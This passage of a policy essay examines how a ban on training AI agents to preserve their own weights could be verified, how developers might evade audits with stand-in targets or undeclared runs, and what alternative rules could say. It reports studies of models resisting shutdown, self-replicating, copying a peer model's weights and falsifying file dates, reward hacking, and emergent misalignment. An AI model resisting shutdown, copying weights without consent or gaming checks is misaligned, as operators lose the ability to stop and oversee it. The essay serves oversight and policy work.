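A ban on self-referential training would allow the spreadsheet task, because its target was a spreadsheet and an inspector would have had no reason to ask about the agent's weights. The ban would also allow a 500-step database repair in which a simulated administrator sometimes stops the agent. If the agent can block the administrator and the scoring rule checks only the database, the task rewards the agent for keeping itself running, although the rule never refers to the agent.

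It is uncertain how often this training produces self-persistence. None of the shutdown or cluster experiments trained a model, so they show how finished models behave but not what made them that way. Zhang and colleagues cite more relevant work by He and colleagues (2025) as showing that models trained by reinforcement learning may develop intermediate goals, such as self-replication, while pursuing something else. Researchers could test the effect directly by training two copies of one model on the same long repairs, with a stop that only one copy could block, and then comparing how the two respond to a shutdown.

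There is even less evidence for the most serious outcome, an agent that copies its weights to new machines without prompting. The UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of spontaneous attempts. The cluster agents aren't a counterexample, because they were instructed to keep themselves available. METR attributes the spread through Hugging Face's servers to a search for clues, not for somewhere else to run.

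So the evidence supports a limited form of the argument. Models sometimes get around a shutdown that would stop them from finishing a task, and in the cleanest test they accepted shutdown as soon as the task was done. That is somewhat reassuring if the task has an end, as a set of maths problems does. But an agent hired to keep a web shop running never finishes its work, so a shutdown always interrupts the task.

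## What an inspector could check in a training run

A ban on self-referential training would not prevent habits that an agent picks up from long tasks, so its value depends on how well inspectors could enforce what it does cover. They would have to establish whether any of the thousands of tasks in a run rewarded the model for preserving its own weights or keeping its own processes running. Researchers call this checking verification, a term from arms control. Most of their work since 2023 has been on methods for answering more general questions, such as how much computing power a run used and what data went into it. Nobody designed these methods to find self-reference, but an audit could combine several of them.

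### Traces from task design to finished weights

Suppose a developer trains a model, M, to keep an inference server running for an hour while a simulated administrator tries to stop it. The developer has put M's own weights on that server, which makes the task self-referential.

The earliest evidence may be in the design documents, where an engineer might have written that the task should teach the agent to protect itself. Such a document is good evidence, but a developer who expects an inspection can avoid writing one. A company may also have another model generate thousands of tasks, without anyone discussing them individually.

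The environment code builds the simulated machines and installs their files. If it installs M's weights directly, the inspector will find a file of perhaps hundreds of gigabytes, which is hard to overlook in a task supposedly about a web shop. But the code could download the weights when the task begins, and then the inspector would find only the download address in the code.

The scoring rule also contains only an address, but it is the best place to start because it shows what the task rewards. An inspector can trace the score to the address, the address to the server, and the server to the weights file it loaded. Prompts are less useful because the developer controls their wording.

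An inspector could not simply search for any connection to M's server, because the harness has to send M a request at every step of every task. The inspector has to separate this connection from the ones that the agent can use or that the scoring rule checks as part of the task. That is easy when the harness runs outside the simulated machines. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, however, the Qwen agents worked on the same machine that served their weights. An agent in that position can reach its own weights whatever its task is.

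Records of finished attempts may show more than the code does. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes the training of an open model for office work, shows what a developer can already store. The training software gives each task and environment a permanent record of origin. An attempt can enter training only if the software can link the task version, the recorded effects on the environment and the grade, and attempts with incomplete evidence are quarantined. An inspector could use such records to look up what an agent did and what earned its score.

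Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector can't tell from a checkpoint which tasks produced it. The inspector could test whether the finished model resists a shutdown, but the model might have learned to resist from ordinary long tasks. Checkpoints are useful mainly for comparison with the weights on the task's server.

### Why chip activity doesn't help

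An inspector cannot identify the target from measurements of power and chip use. If the developer replaces a web shop with M's server, the training chips do the same calculations on different text. The second copy of M needs chips to run on, but those look like any other inference chips, and a permitted task with another model as its target would need them too. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) made the general point that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

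Even telling training from other work is difficult. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three rules for recognising training from electricity use. The tests included five loads that only resembled training, and every rule classed all five as training at least 97% of the time. One load did all the calculations of a training step and then discarded the result. Another was a loop unrelated to machine learning that used power in the same rhythm as training.

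The rules also missed some real training. Agent training is often asynchronous, meaning that machines don't wait for one another, and two of the rules detected asynchronous training in only 59% and 47% of cases.

More detailed measurements still wouldn't give an inspector the information they need. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings of the current drawn by a chip during 62 runs, about 23 hours in total. The runs included ordinary training, training that alternated with inference, training with disguised timing, and non-AI calculations. All the AI runs used one model design with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Even a perfect version of this test would only confirm that the developer was training a model, which the developer had already declared.

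### The audit, step by step

Shavit's paper also sketched an audit that later researchers have developed. The audit assumes that the developer wants to break the rules but will do so only if it expects to get away with it. For a ban on self-referential training, the audit could have four steps.

**The developer declares the run.** The declaration lists the starting weights, the training code, the chips, and every environment with its prompts and scoring rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a false declaration from an honest one that describes something forbidden in the hope that nobody will notice. Repeating parts of the run can expose a false declaration, but finding a forbidden task that the developer has openly listed requires examining the environments.

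**The developer commits to its files** by giving the inspector a cryptographic hash of each one and keeping the files themselves. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. If the inspector later asks for environment 4,312, the developer has to produce the original, because a cleaned-up version would not match the hash. During the run, the developer also hands over a hash of each checkpoint.

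**The inspector replays samples of the run.** Starting from one checkpoint, the inspector repeats the declared training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore measure a relative error:

E = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

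Wᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, Wᵢ is the one the developer declared for the end, and Ŵᵢ is the inspector's own result. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If training moved the weights by 10 units and the inspector ends up 0.1 units from the declared checkpoint, the error is about 1%. If the developer had secretly added tasks that left the declared checkpoint 3 units from the inspector's result, the error would be about 30%.

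Choi and colleagues tried this on a small GPT-2 model, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. In one test they added undeclared programming text, equal to 5% of the data, to a single segment. Replaying that segment exposed the addition, but an inspector who replayed two of the 18 segments at random would have had a one-in-nine chance of choosing it. The addition also caused a suspicious jump in the weights, which would help the inspector decide where to look. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

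Another, cheaper test checks whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data the model supposedly just saw. It adds about 1.3% to the cost of training. However, it can only show that declared data is missing from the training run, because an inspector can't test for data that nobody has mentioned.

*OVIG* (2026) lets the parties choose the length of the replayed segments. Shorter segments locate a discrepancy more precisely but require more checkpoints, and Shavit estimates that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes.

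Choi and colleagues state that their replay protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method that developers use to train agents. A replay protocol has to stop a developer from inventing a false history that leads to the same weights. For ordinary text, Choi and colleagues calculate the order of the training data from a hash of the data itself, so a developer who later changes one text gets a new order that no longer fits the checkpoints. In reinforcement learning, the model creates its training data during training, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand. Shavit left this problem open. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might check whether the developer generated the data in a way that would make cheating easier, but they don't work out how.

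The gap may be narrower for a rule about tasks. The agent's attempts don't exist before training, but the environments usually do, so the developer could commit in advance to a full list of environments and their order. The inspector could then take the stored attempts from one segment of the run, recompute their scores and replay the update to the weights. A dishonest developer might still pass off attempts at a forbidden task as attempts at a permitted one, and no published test shows how often an inspector would notice.

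**The inspector searches the training environments for copies of the model being trained.** For each task, the inspector finds the scoring rule's target, opens any weights file there and compares it with the run's checkpoints. If an environment downloads its target, the developer has to keep a log of what was downloaded. Software could do most of this, with people reviewing the unclear cases.

### Recognising a disguised copy

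An inspector can use a hash to check that a file is the one the developer committed to, but hashes are poor for finding copies of that file. Suppose the developer compresses M before putting it on the task's server, by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4. The compressed model gives similar answers, but its hash is completely different from M's. Running one more training step or saving the same numbers in a different file format would also change the hash completely. A search for matching hashes would therefore miss any copy that the developer had altered, even slightly, to hide it.

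A similarity test would catch more. The inspector unpacks the compressed file and calculates its distance from each checkpoint, as a share of the checkpoint's overall size. If rounding moved the weights by 10%, the distance is 10%. Two models of the same design that started from different random weights have mostly unrelated numbers, so they would typically be about 140% apart (the square root of two, like the distance between the tips of two arrows of length one at right angles). That gap is wide enough to recognise a compressed copy.

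Models built from the same base are harder to tell apart. If M began as a public Qwen model, many other versions of Qwen, including ones that belong to customers, will also be a few per cent away from M. The inspector could look at the direction of the change from the original Qwen as well as its size. A file from M's run should have changed in much the same direction as M, and another company's version in a different direction.

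This should work in principle, but Choi and colleagues designed their distance measure to check replays and don't report how well it would identify compressed or further-trained copies. A rule that relied on weight matching would need published error rates for both kinds of copy. The inspector would also need to compare the models' predictions to catch copies with reordered internal units.

### How many environments to inspect

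Software may not be able to tell what an environment really rewards, and people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Suppose that a share p of the environments is prohibited, and that an inspector who examines a prohibited one recognises it with probability q. A single random draw then exposes a violation with probability pq, and n draws expose at least one with probability

1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

The table shows the result when one environment in a thousand is prohibited (p = 0.1%).

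| Chance of recognising a prohibited environment (q) | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |

An inspector who recognises one violation in ten needs about ten times as many samples as one who recognises them all. If 0.1% of environments are prohibited, the first inspector would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a violation. The T1 model trained on 15,000 tasks in total. At the same rate, 15 of those tasks would be prohibited, and the first inspector would have a 21% chance of missing all 15 even after reading every task.

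The formula also overstates the inspector's chance of finding a violation, because it treats each recognition as independent. A developer would probably make all the prohibited tasks from one template, with the same disguise. If the inspector has a 10% chance of seeing through that disguise and otherwise misses every task that uses it, reading 1,000 samples finds a violation only 6% of the time, and reading more can never raise that above 10%. Training on a stand-in would lower q further, because the weights on the server would not be the agent's.

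It is also unclear how small p could be and still matter, because the shutdown and replication experiments tested finished models.

Inspectors can improve their odds by filtering the environments instead of choosing at random. Most tasks don't involve acting on a model. If software could set aside every environment that contains no weights file and can't reach an inference server, people might be able to read all the rest. The developer would then have to hide that a model was present, which is harder than hiding which model it was.

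### False alarms

An automatic search will also flag tasks that break no rule. Suppose it finds all 15 prohibited tasks in a run of 15,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The inspector then has about 300 false alarms to work through, and fewer than one flagged task in twenty is a violation.

Some false alarms would be tasks in which an agent maintains its own server at the operator's request, as a hospital might want. If the ban makes an exception for such maintenance, the inspector has to read the task to see what the simulated operator asked for. Others would arise because developers can use the same model for several jobs. M might play the customer in a task about a web shop, or grade the agent's answers. The environment then has a working connection to M for reasons unrelated to M's survival.

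Air and colleagues faced a similar problem when they considered how to detect a self-replicating agent on a real network. The signs would be large file transfers, unusual chip use, new inference servers and scans for other machines. But their agents moved the weights by several methods and set up each copy differently, so a defender could not rely on a fixed pattern. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder, according to figures they cite from the security firm Mandiant. They also point out that large model transfers and inference servers are routine in machine learning.

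An inspector with stored records doesn't have to act faster than the agent, but legitimate transfers are even more common in a training cluster than on most networks. The cluster repeatedly sends M's new weights to the inference servers, saves checkpoints and restores them after a crash. Its recovery software keeps M's processes running through failures, which is what the ban forbids training M to do. This is harmless here because the software does the work and M gets no reward for it. The inspector therefore can't establish a violation from a transfer log alone and has to connect each suspicious transfer to a task and its score.

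### Keeping the developer's secrets

Developers have good reasons not to open their files to outsiders. The training environments reveal what a company wants its next model to do, and the weights are the product itself. States would be at least as cautious. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check one another's compliance with several kinds of AI agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, describes the ideal as a scheme that demonstrates compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

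Shavit's solution is a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer loads its files there, the cluster checks them against the hashes and runs the agreed tests, and the inspector learns only whether the run passed. Some AI chips already have a related feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep hidden from each other. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic, but they expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

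This secrecy makes disguised tasks harder to recognise. A program that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals very little, but it can apply only the tests that somebody devised beforehand. A human inspector could follow up an odd detail in the environment, but would also learn the company's methods. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI model could examine code and data inside the sealed system. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is hopeful that new tools can make AI rules credible without exposing secrets. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply for self-reference. One team would hide self-persistence tasks among ordinary ones, and another would have a model look for them, to measure q.

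Much of the rest is still only proposed, including the trusted clusters, the chips that log their own activity and the tamper-proof sensors. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of these technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Choi and colleagues ran their tests only on models with at most a billion parameters. Developers could start using hashed lists of environments and complete records of attempts much sooner, because these require no new hardware.

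### Runs that nobody declares

A company could leave the forbidden tasks out of its declared run and train a copy of the model on them elsewhere. To prevent this, Shavit proposes a register of all specialised AI chips, with random inspections. Each chip would save traces of the weights in its memory, and its owner would have to explain them. He calculates that with ten million chips in the world, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year for a 90% chance of catching any run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. That would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

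Small runs are much harder to catch. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit's table gives 771 inspections a year to catch a run of about that size, but 24,300 to catch one the size of GPT-3's, which used about a thirtieth of the computing power. Teaching self-persistence to an existing model might take far less computing power than GPT-3's training did. Shavit's scheme excludes small-scale training and the further training of existing models, and Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A ban on a type of task would also have to cover all of a model's training data. Baker and colleagues say in a footnote that their methods should be able to verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with little computing power.

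Inspectors could also ask the developer to account for its chip time. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and inspectors can account for 95% of their use, the missing 5% equals 500 chips running for the whole period, which may be plenty for a few hundred extra tasks. Baker and colleagues doubt that measurements can be very precise, because a chip may do anything from less than 1% to about 90% of the calculations it is capable of.

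A company gets limited use from a secretly trained model until it deploys the model, which risks detection. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. If the company claims the model came from the declared run, the model's weights won't match that run's last checkpoint. If the company splices the secret training into the declared history, the weights may jump at the join, as they did when Choi and colleagues spliced two GPT-2 runs. But a small amount of training might change the weights too little to stand out, and the requirement wouldn't cover a model the company used only internally on a few machines.

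Employees might report violations that the instruments miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the measures closest to ready, since both have precedents and need no new technology. These measures' success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to the company. Hundreds of people may work on a leading model, but two or three might be enough to add a folder of tasks to a training run.

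## Proxy workloads: training on a stand-in for the agent

A developer might be able to produce an agent that is good at keeping itself running without hiding any training tasks. The scoring rule R(x) gives the same reward for keeping x running whatever x is, and an agent normally gets the location of x from its instructions or a settings file. The developer could therefore use another program as x throughout training, declare every task, and pass the audit because no task refers to the agent. After training, when a ban on training no longer applies, the developer could give the agent the location of its own weights instead.

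Better audits wouldn't solve the problem of proxy workloads, because an inspector who examines the target will find exactly what the developer declared. The people who draft the rule have to decide how closely a permitted target may resemble the agent. The protection they lose by permitting a close stand-in depends on how much an agent learns about preserving itself from preserving the stand-in.

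### Four stand-ins, from near to far

| Stand-in | Would a ban on self-reference cover it? | An innocent reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint of the agent | Yes, if it comes from the current run. Otherwise only if it falls within the distance limit | Customers still use the older version, and its servers have to stay up |
| Another developer's model | No | Cloud companies host other developers' models for paying customers |
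| A dummy service under attack | No | Agents need practice at keeping a service up while an intruder tries to take it down |
| An ordinary business service | No | Customers pay for this work |

Earlier versions of the agent are the hardest to judge. A company may keep last year's model in service for customers who built products on it, and want an agent that can look after the servers that run it. If this year's training started from the old model's file, that file belongs to the run and the ban covers it. If the file comes from a separate line of training, whether the ban covers it depends on the distance measure. A developer trying to evade the rule could pick a release just beyond the limit and lose little, since two generations of one company's models probably run on much the same server software.

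Another developer's model comes with a better excuse, because forbidding it would mean forbidding companies to train agents for a service they already sell.

A company could also defend training with the dummy service when the task rewards resisting an administrator. It could reasonably want its agent to resist an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password and who, from inside the machine, looks just like the administrator. But unless the agent can tell the two apart, and the scoring rule checks that it did, the task also rewards resisting the real administrator.

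How closely a stand-in resembles the agent is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Training an agent to keep Qwen's server up for a willing customer uses a stand-in very much like the agent, but it doesn't train resistance to anybody. A task built around a dummy service, which has almost nothing in common with the agent, can reward hiding from an administrator and undoing their commands.

### Whether skill carries over

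Evading the ban in this way is pointless unless the training transfers from keeping the stand-in running to keeping the agent itself running. The skill may transfer without the inclination, so an agent could learn from a dummy service how to resist an administrator's attempts at shutdown and still never do so on its own behalf.

In the replication experiments, general-purpose models seemed to copy other models about as well as they copied themselves, though they hadn't been trained to do either. Practice on one set of system tasks appears to help with others. The T1 model, for example, did better on a separate set of command-line tasks after its reward training. But its training and test tasks both covered a broad mix of work, so we can't tell how much practice on databases, say, would help with inference servers.

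Studies of reward hacking more cleanly separate the tasks a model trains on from those it is tested on. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the work, for instance by altering the tests that check a program. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable scoring. After training on some of the exploits, models became better at others they had not trained on. The Qwen models improved only when the researchers asked them to hack, so they had learned how to hack but had little tendency to do it unprompted. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models improved with or without such a request.

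Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, in a varied set of coding environments where cheating was rewarded. They then tested the models in new environments, including one where the model could take more processors than it was supposed to have, a useful skill for a replicating agent. Cheating there increased steadily as training on the other environments went on. The model also did the long calculations in advance and reused the results during the timed test, a trick the researchers had not expected. In other new environments, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models had learned a collection of specific methods, without much drive to keep searching for new ones.

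Such uneven transfer offers little protection against a developer who deliberately evades the prohibition, because that developer chooses the stand-in. Running another model's inference server can take the same commands as running the agent's own, with a different file path. The agent would get no practice at finding its own weights or getting past the access controls that protect them. It would need those skills to act without help, but not if the developer intends to give it the location and permissions.

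### Whether inclination carries over

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and trained them further on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If examples of insecure code can have this effect, tasks that reward a model for defying a simulated administrator might make it more defiant in general, whatever it was protecting in those tasks.

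The apparent reason for the behaviour matters. Betley's team found no broad misalignment when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a stated purpose can hide the misalignment instead of removing it. GPT-4.1 models trained on this version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question came with a similar note about preparing class materials, and almost never without the note. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%. A training task that describes the administrator as an intruder might likewise hide the misalignment rather than prevent it.

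Mixing in harmless data can also hide misalignment. In one test, a fifth of the training recipes contained poison, and all the poisoned recipes were for fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another test, a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. GPT-4o then passed the usual tests but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string.

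For a model trained to outlast an administrator, the equivalent of the fishing trip would be a server with an administrator on it, where the habit would do the most harm. Asking the model in a chat how it feels about shutdown would probably reveal nothing. Proxy tasks would also be a small part of a large run. Dubiński and colleagues still saw the effect with only 5% insecure code, but that is fifty times the share of prohibited tasks in the earlier sampling example.

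The effect also varies widely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it usually grew as a model learned its narrow data more thoroughly, but that some test questions brought it out much more than others. They also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the answers with the most votes produced some broad misalignment, though those with the fewest produced more. Part of the effect may therefore come from new training weakening a model's earlier safety training. An inspector who saw a model behave worse after a training run couldn't assume that any of the tasks had taught it to.

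All these models learned by imitating example answers, whereas developers train agents largely by rewarding the agents' own attempts. Training a model to imitate its own answers is closer to how agents are trained, and it weakened the effect in GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a particular instruction. When later tests included that instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had learned from its own answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's.

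The main positive result for reward training came from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025. They told a model about possible cheats, through its prompt or invented documents, and then trained it in the company's real coding environments. In unrelated tests after it learned to cheat, the model also engaged in sabotage, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developer's aims.

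Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. Most of their models learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. In four runs where Olmo models had learned about the cheats from invented documents, the average failure rate over six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of the failure came from one test, Frame Colleague. Two runs of the same small model, with different random seeds, failed that test 65% and 39% of the time.

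Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no advance information about the cheats and saw almost no misalignment on the same six tests. Both models did become misaligned when trained to imitate Betley's insecure code. The researchers also told the models that cheating was completely unacceptable while still rewarding them for it, and this didn't make the models misbehave more broadly. That setup is a fairly close parallel to rewarding an agent for defying an administrator. A commenter on the post knew of several unpublished attempts that had also failed to produce the effect, so the published studies may make it look more common than it is.

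Rewarding an agent for protecting a stand-in would probably teach it to act the same way in similar settings, but is much less likely to change its character. None of these studies tested whether an agent's own server counts as a similar setting to somebody else's. To find out, researchers could train two copies of one model to keep an inference server up against a simulated administrator. One copy would knowingly protect its own weights, and the other would knowingly protect a different model's. If both later resisted their own shutdown equally often, forbidding only the self-referential task would achieve very little. If the copy that had protected its own weights resisted much more, the target would matter as much as the proposed ban assumes.

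### Models that protected other models

Some evidence suggests that models don't treat themselves as a special target to begin with. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism, tested eight leading models. Each worked for a fictional company on a task that, if done faithfully, would lead to the shutdown of a peer model. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, and they learned only how well they had worked with the peer in the past.

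*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes one of these tasks. The model must move files off a server that is about to shut down, but only those updated in 2025 or later. The peer's weights date from 2024, so a model that follows the instruction leaves them behind. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials, and in one example it changed the file's date to make it qualify.

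Having a peer also changed how some models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials without a peer and 31% with one. Fortune also reports that Gemini 3 Flash, in its written reasoning, gave the peer's need for a partner as a reason to stay on.

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports several criticisms of the peer-preservation study, including that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai expected protective behaviour from models trained on human writing, so the apparent loyalty may be imitation. Others thought the study treated the models too much like people. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. The outcome is enough to matter for a rule about training, because an operator loses control of the peer's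 weights whatever the reason for the copying.

The replication tested five of the models and mostly confirmed that they protect a peer more when they have worked well with it. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty points, and the original team also got different results when they ran it again in their own set-up. The 99.7% originally reported for Gemini 3 Flash may therefore no longer be accurate for the model that customers get.

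The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they protected an AI, which counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AIs in particular. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developer publishes its training stages, the protective behaviour was already present after the stage in which the model only imitated example answers, and the overall level of this behaviour changed little in later stages.

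If models tend to protect whatever they regard as a colleague, rewarding an agent for rescuing another model's weights could strengthen the same tendency as rewarding it for rescuing its own. That task is workload E in the earlier table, and a ban based on self-reference would allow it. But the evidence is indirect, because Potter's team tested finished models and did not train any to protect a peer. Training an agent to protect its own weights could still have a different effect from training it to protect a peer's, even if models don't treat their own weights differently in their behaviour.

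### What an imperfect rule would still do

The rule is arguably worth having even if a determined developer can get around it. It would forbid the most direct way of training an agent to preserve itself, make evasion harder, and make violations difficult to dispute once an inspector had found them.

The claim about direct training is well founded. An agent rewarded for keeping its own weights in service against its operator's wishes practises the behaviour the operator fears, so that behaviour doesn't have to transfer from a different task. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that bad behaviour was most common when the test resembled the training.

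However, a rule based only on which file is on the server could miss some very direct training. A developer could put Qwen's weights there and tell the agent that they are its own. If the agent believed this, it would be practising self-preservation on a target that the rule permits. Drafters could also forbid tasks that tell the agent it is the target. A developer could evade that by leaving the claim out, but the tasks would then teach much less self-preservation, and the developer would have to rely on transfer from protecting Qwen's weights to protecting the agent's own.

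The argument about effort is weaker. An engineer can replace one weights file with another in minutes. Secrecy is harder, since the developer needs a plausible business reason for the task and has to keep the real one out of its documents. Later, somebody has to give the agent access to its own weights, which may leave a trace in the company's records. Even secrecy takes little effort for a cloud company that already trains agents to look after other firms' models, because it has a true business reason for the task.

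The last part of the case is the strongest. If a scoring rule checks a server that is running a checkpoint from the same training run, the developer can't claim that the target was a web shop. An inspector can establish this from the files without proving anyone's intent.

A company can clearly violate the rule without meaning to. Suppose it trains M to look after its computing cluster, and the tasks use whichever model the cluster is serving at the time, which could be M during the training run. An exception for maintenance at the operator's request would also reopen some of the dispute over what counts as a violation. One solution is to treat any self-referential task outside the exception as a violation and let the penalty depend on intent.

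### Whom the rule would stop

A deliberate evader wants an agent that preserves itself and will choose whichever stand-in task transfers best to that behavior. Each task may look ordinary. Signs of evasion are more likely to appear in engineers' messages to one another, and in the later decision to give the agent access to its weights, than in the training environments an inspector examines.

Most developers who train these skills have no such aim. A company that sells repair agents rewards its model for fixing web shops, databases and inference servers because customers need them fixed. It never tells the agent where its own weights are, and its staff have nothing to report. Its agent may still end up with nearly the same skills as the evader's, and if it later uses them to keep itself running without permission, nobody will have broken the rule.

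The rule would probably most affect a company that wanted an inference server for its training tasks and would have used its own model because the file was already on the cluster. Such a company isn't interested in self-preservation or trying to evade the law. Once the law forbids the task, the company will use Qwen instead. Whether that makes its agent any safer depends on how the experiment with two copies of one model would turn out.

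## Other places to draw the line

If a ban on self-referential training mainly leads companies to train on Qwen instead of their own model, its drafters may have picked the wrong feature to ban. They could extend the ban to tasks that target any AI model, or forbid training an agent to resist being stopped, whatever the target. They could also judge the developer's purpose, or keep the ban on self-referential tasks and allow exceptions for supervised safety research. Lawmakers have faced similar choices with computer worms, spyware and poison gas, and some of their wording would carry over to training.

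### Any model's weights, without consent

The smallest change would be to treat all models alike. The rule could read: *No developer may reward a model in training for copying any AI model's weights, or keeping them in service, without the consent of the operator in the task.* "Operator" means the simulated operator.

An inspector would need to see whether the scoring rule checks an AI model and what the simulated operator asked for. This is easier than enforcing a self-reference rule, because the inspector doesn't have to decide whether the file on the server is the agent, last year's version of it or a compressed copy, or measure how much two sets of weights differ and justify a limit. The rule would still need a minimum model size or ability, because a web shop may include a small model that recommends products, and an agent copying that model isn't a concern.

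California's computer crime law also combines copying with a lack of consent. *Section 502* of the California Penal Code (2024) defines a "computer contaminant" as instructions designed to alter, destroy, record or send information on a computer "without the intent or permission of the owner of the information". Its examples are viruses and worms, which it describes as "self-replicating or self-propagating". The California Legislature (2009) used the same definition in a bill long before language models could run commands.

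Self-replication is only an example in this definition. A program that secretly deletes files can be a contaminant even if it never copies itself, and a program that copies itself around a company's network with the company's permission is not one. The test is whether the owner of the information consented, and the owner may not be the agent's operator. An agent that copied a closed model's weights out of a data centre without permission would arguably meet the definition, because the developer owns those weights. An agent that ran on open weights and copied them to a server it had paid for might not, since the licence allows anyone to copy them. A rule about training should therefore specify whose consent is required.

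The law also punishes a later act than a training ban would. The offence is to knowingly introduce a contaminant into a computer, so that provision doesn't cover a person who only writes one. Another provision exempts acts within the scope of lawful employment if they are "reasonably necessary to the performance of their work assignment". This presumably protects an analyst who releases a virus on a test machine. The same exemption would make a training ban ineffective, because nearly everyone who trains a large model does it as part of their job.

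Cloud companies would have little reason to object to this rule, because their customers want their models kept running. Security firms would object if they train agents to practise stealing weights, which is one way to test a developer's security. Other critics would say that developers could get around the rule. A developer who can't use Qwen as the stand-in could use a large database, and the agent would still learn to hide from an administrator and move big files to new machines. The agent would miss only the practice at starting an inference server, which the developer could teach in a separate task with the operator's consent.

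### Resisting a stop, whatever the target

A rule about resistance would close that loophole. It could read: *No developer may reward a model in training for evading, disabling or undoing a stop by someone who, within the task, is entitled to order it.*

An inspector would need to know who in the task is entitled to stop the agent or the service, whether the agent can prevent the stop, and how the task scores an agent that does. The inspector could check the scoring by comparing two attempts at the same task, one in which the agent accepts the stop and one in which it blocks the stop and carries on. If the second attempt scores higher, the task breaks the rule. The inspector doesn't need to know the target or the developer's motives for this test. It would also catch the long database repair described earlier, although nobody designed that task to teach resistance.

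Developers of long tasks would object for the same reason, since many of their environments might fail the test by accident. They could fix these environments by putting the stop mechanism where the agent can't reach it, or by giving a stopped agent credit for the work it has already done. Either change takes engineering time, but the agent would still learn the commercially useful skill. The rule also has its own gap. An agent that quietly copies its weights before anybody tries to stop it has not resisted a stop, so a training task that rewarded this would pass.

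Security companies would object more strongly, and they have won a similar argument before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods need export controls. In 2013 they added products connected with "intrusion software". The digital rights organisation Access Now says the states wanted to control products like those of FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold software for spying on phones and computers.

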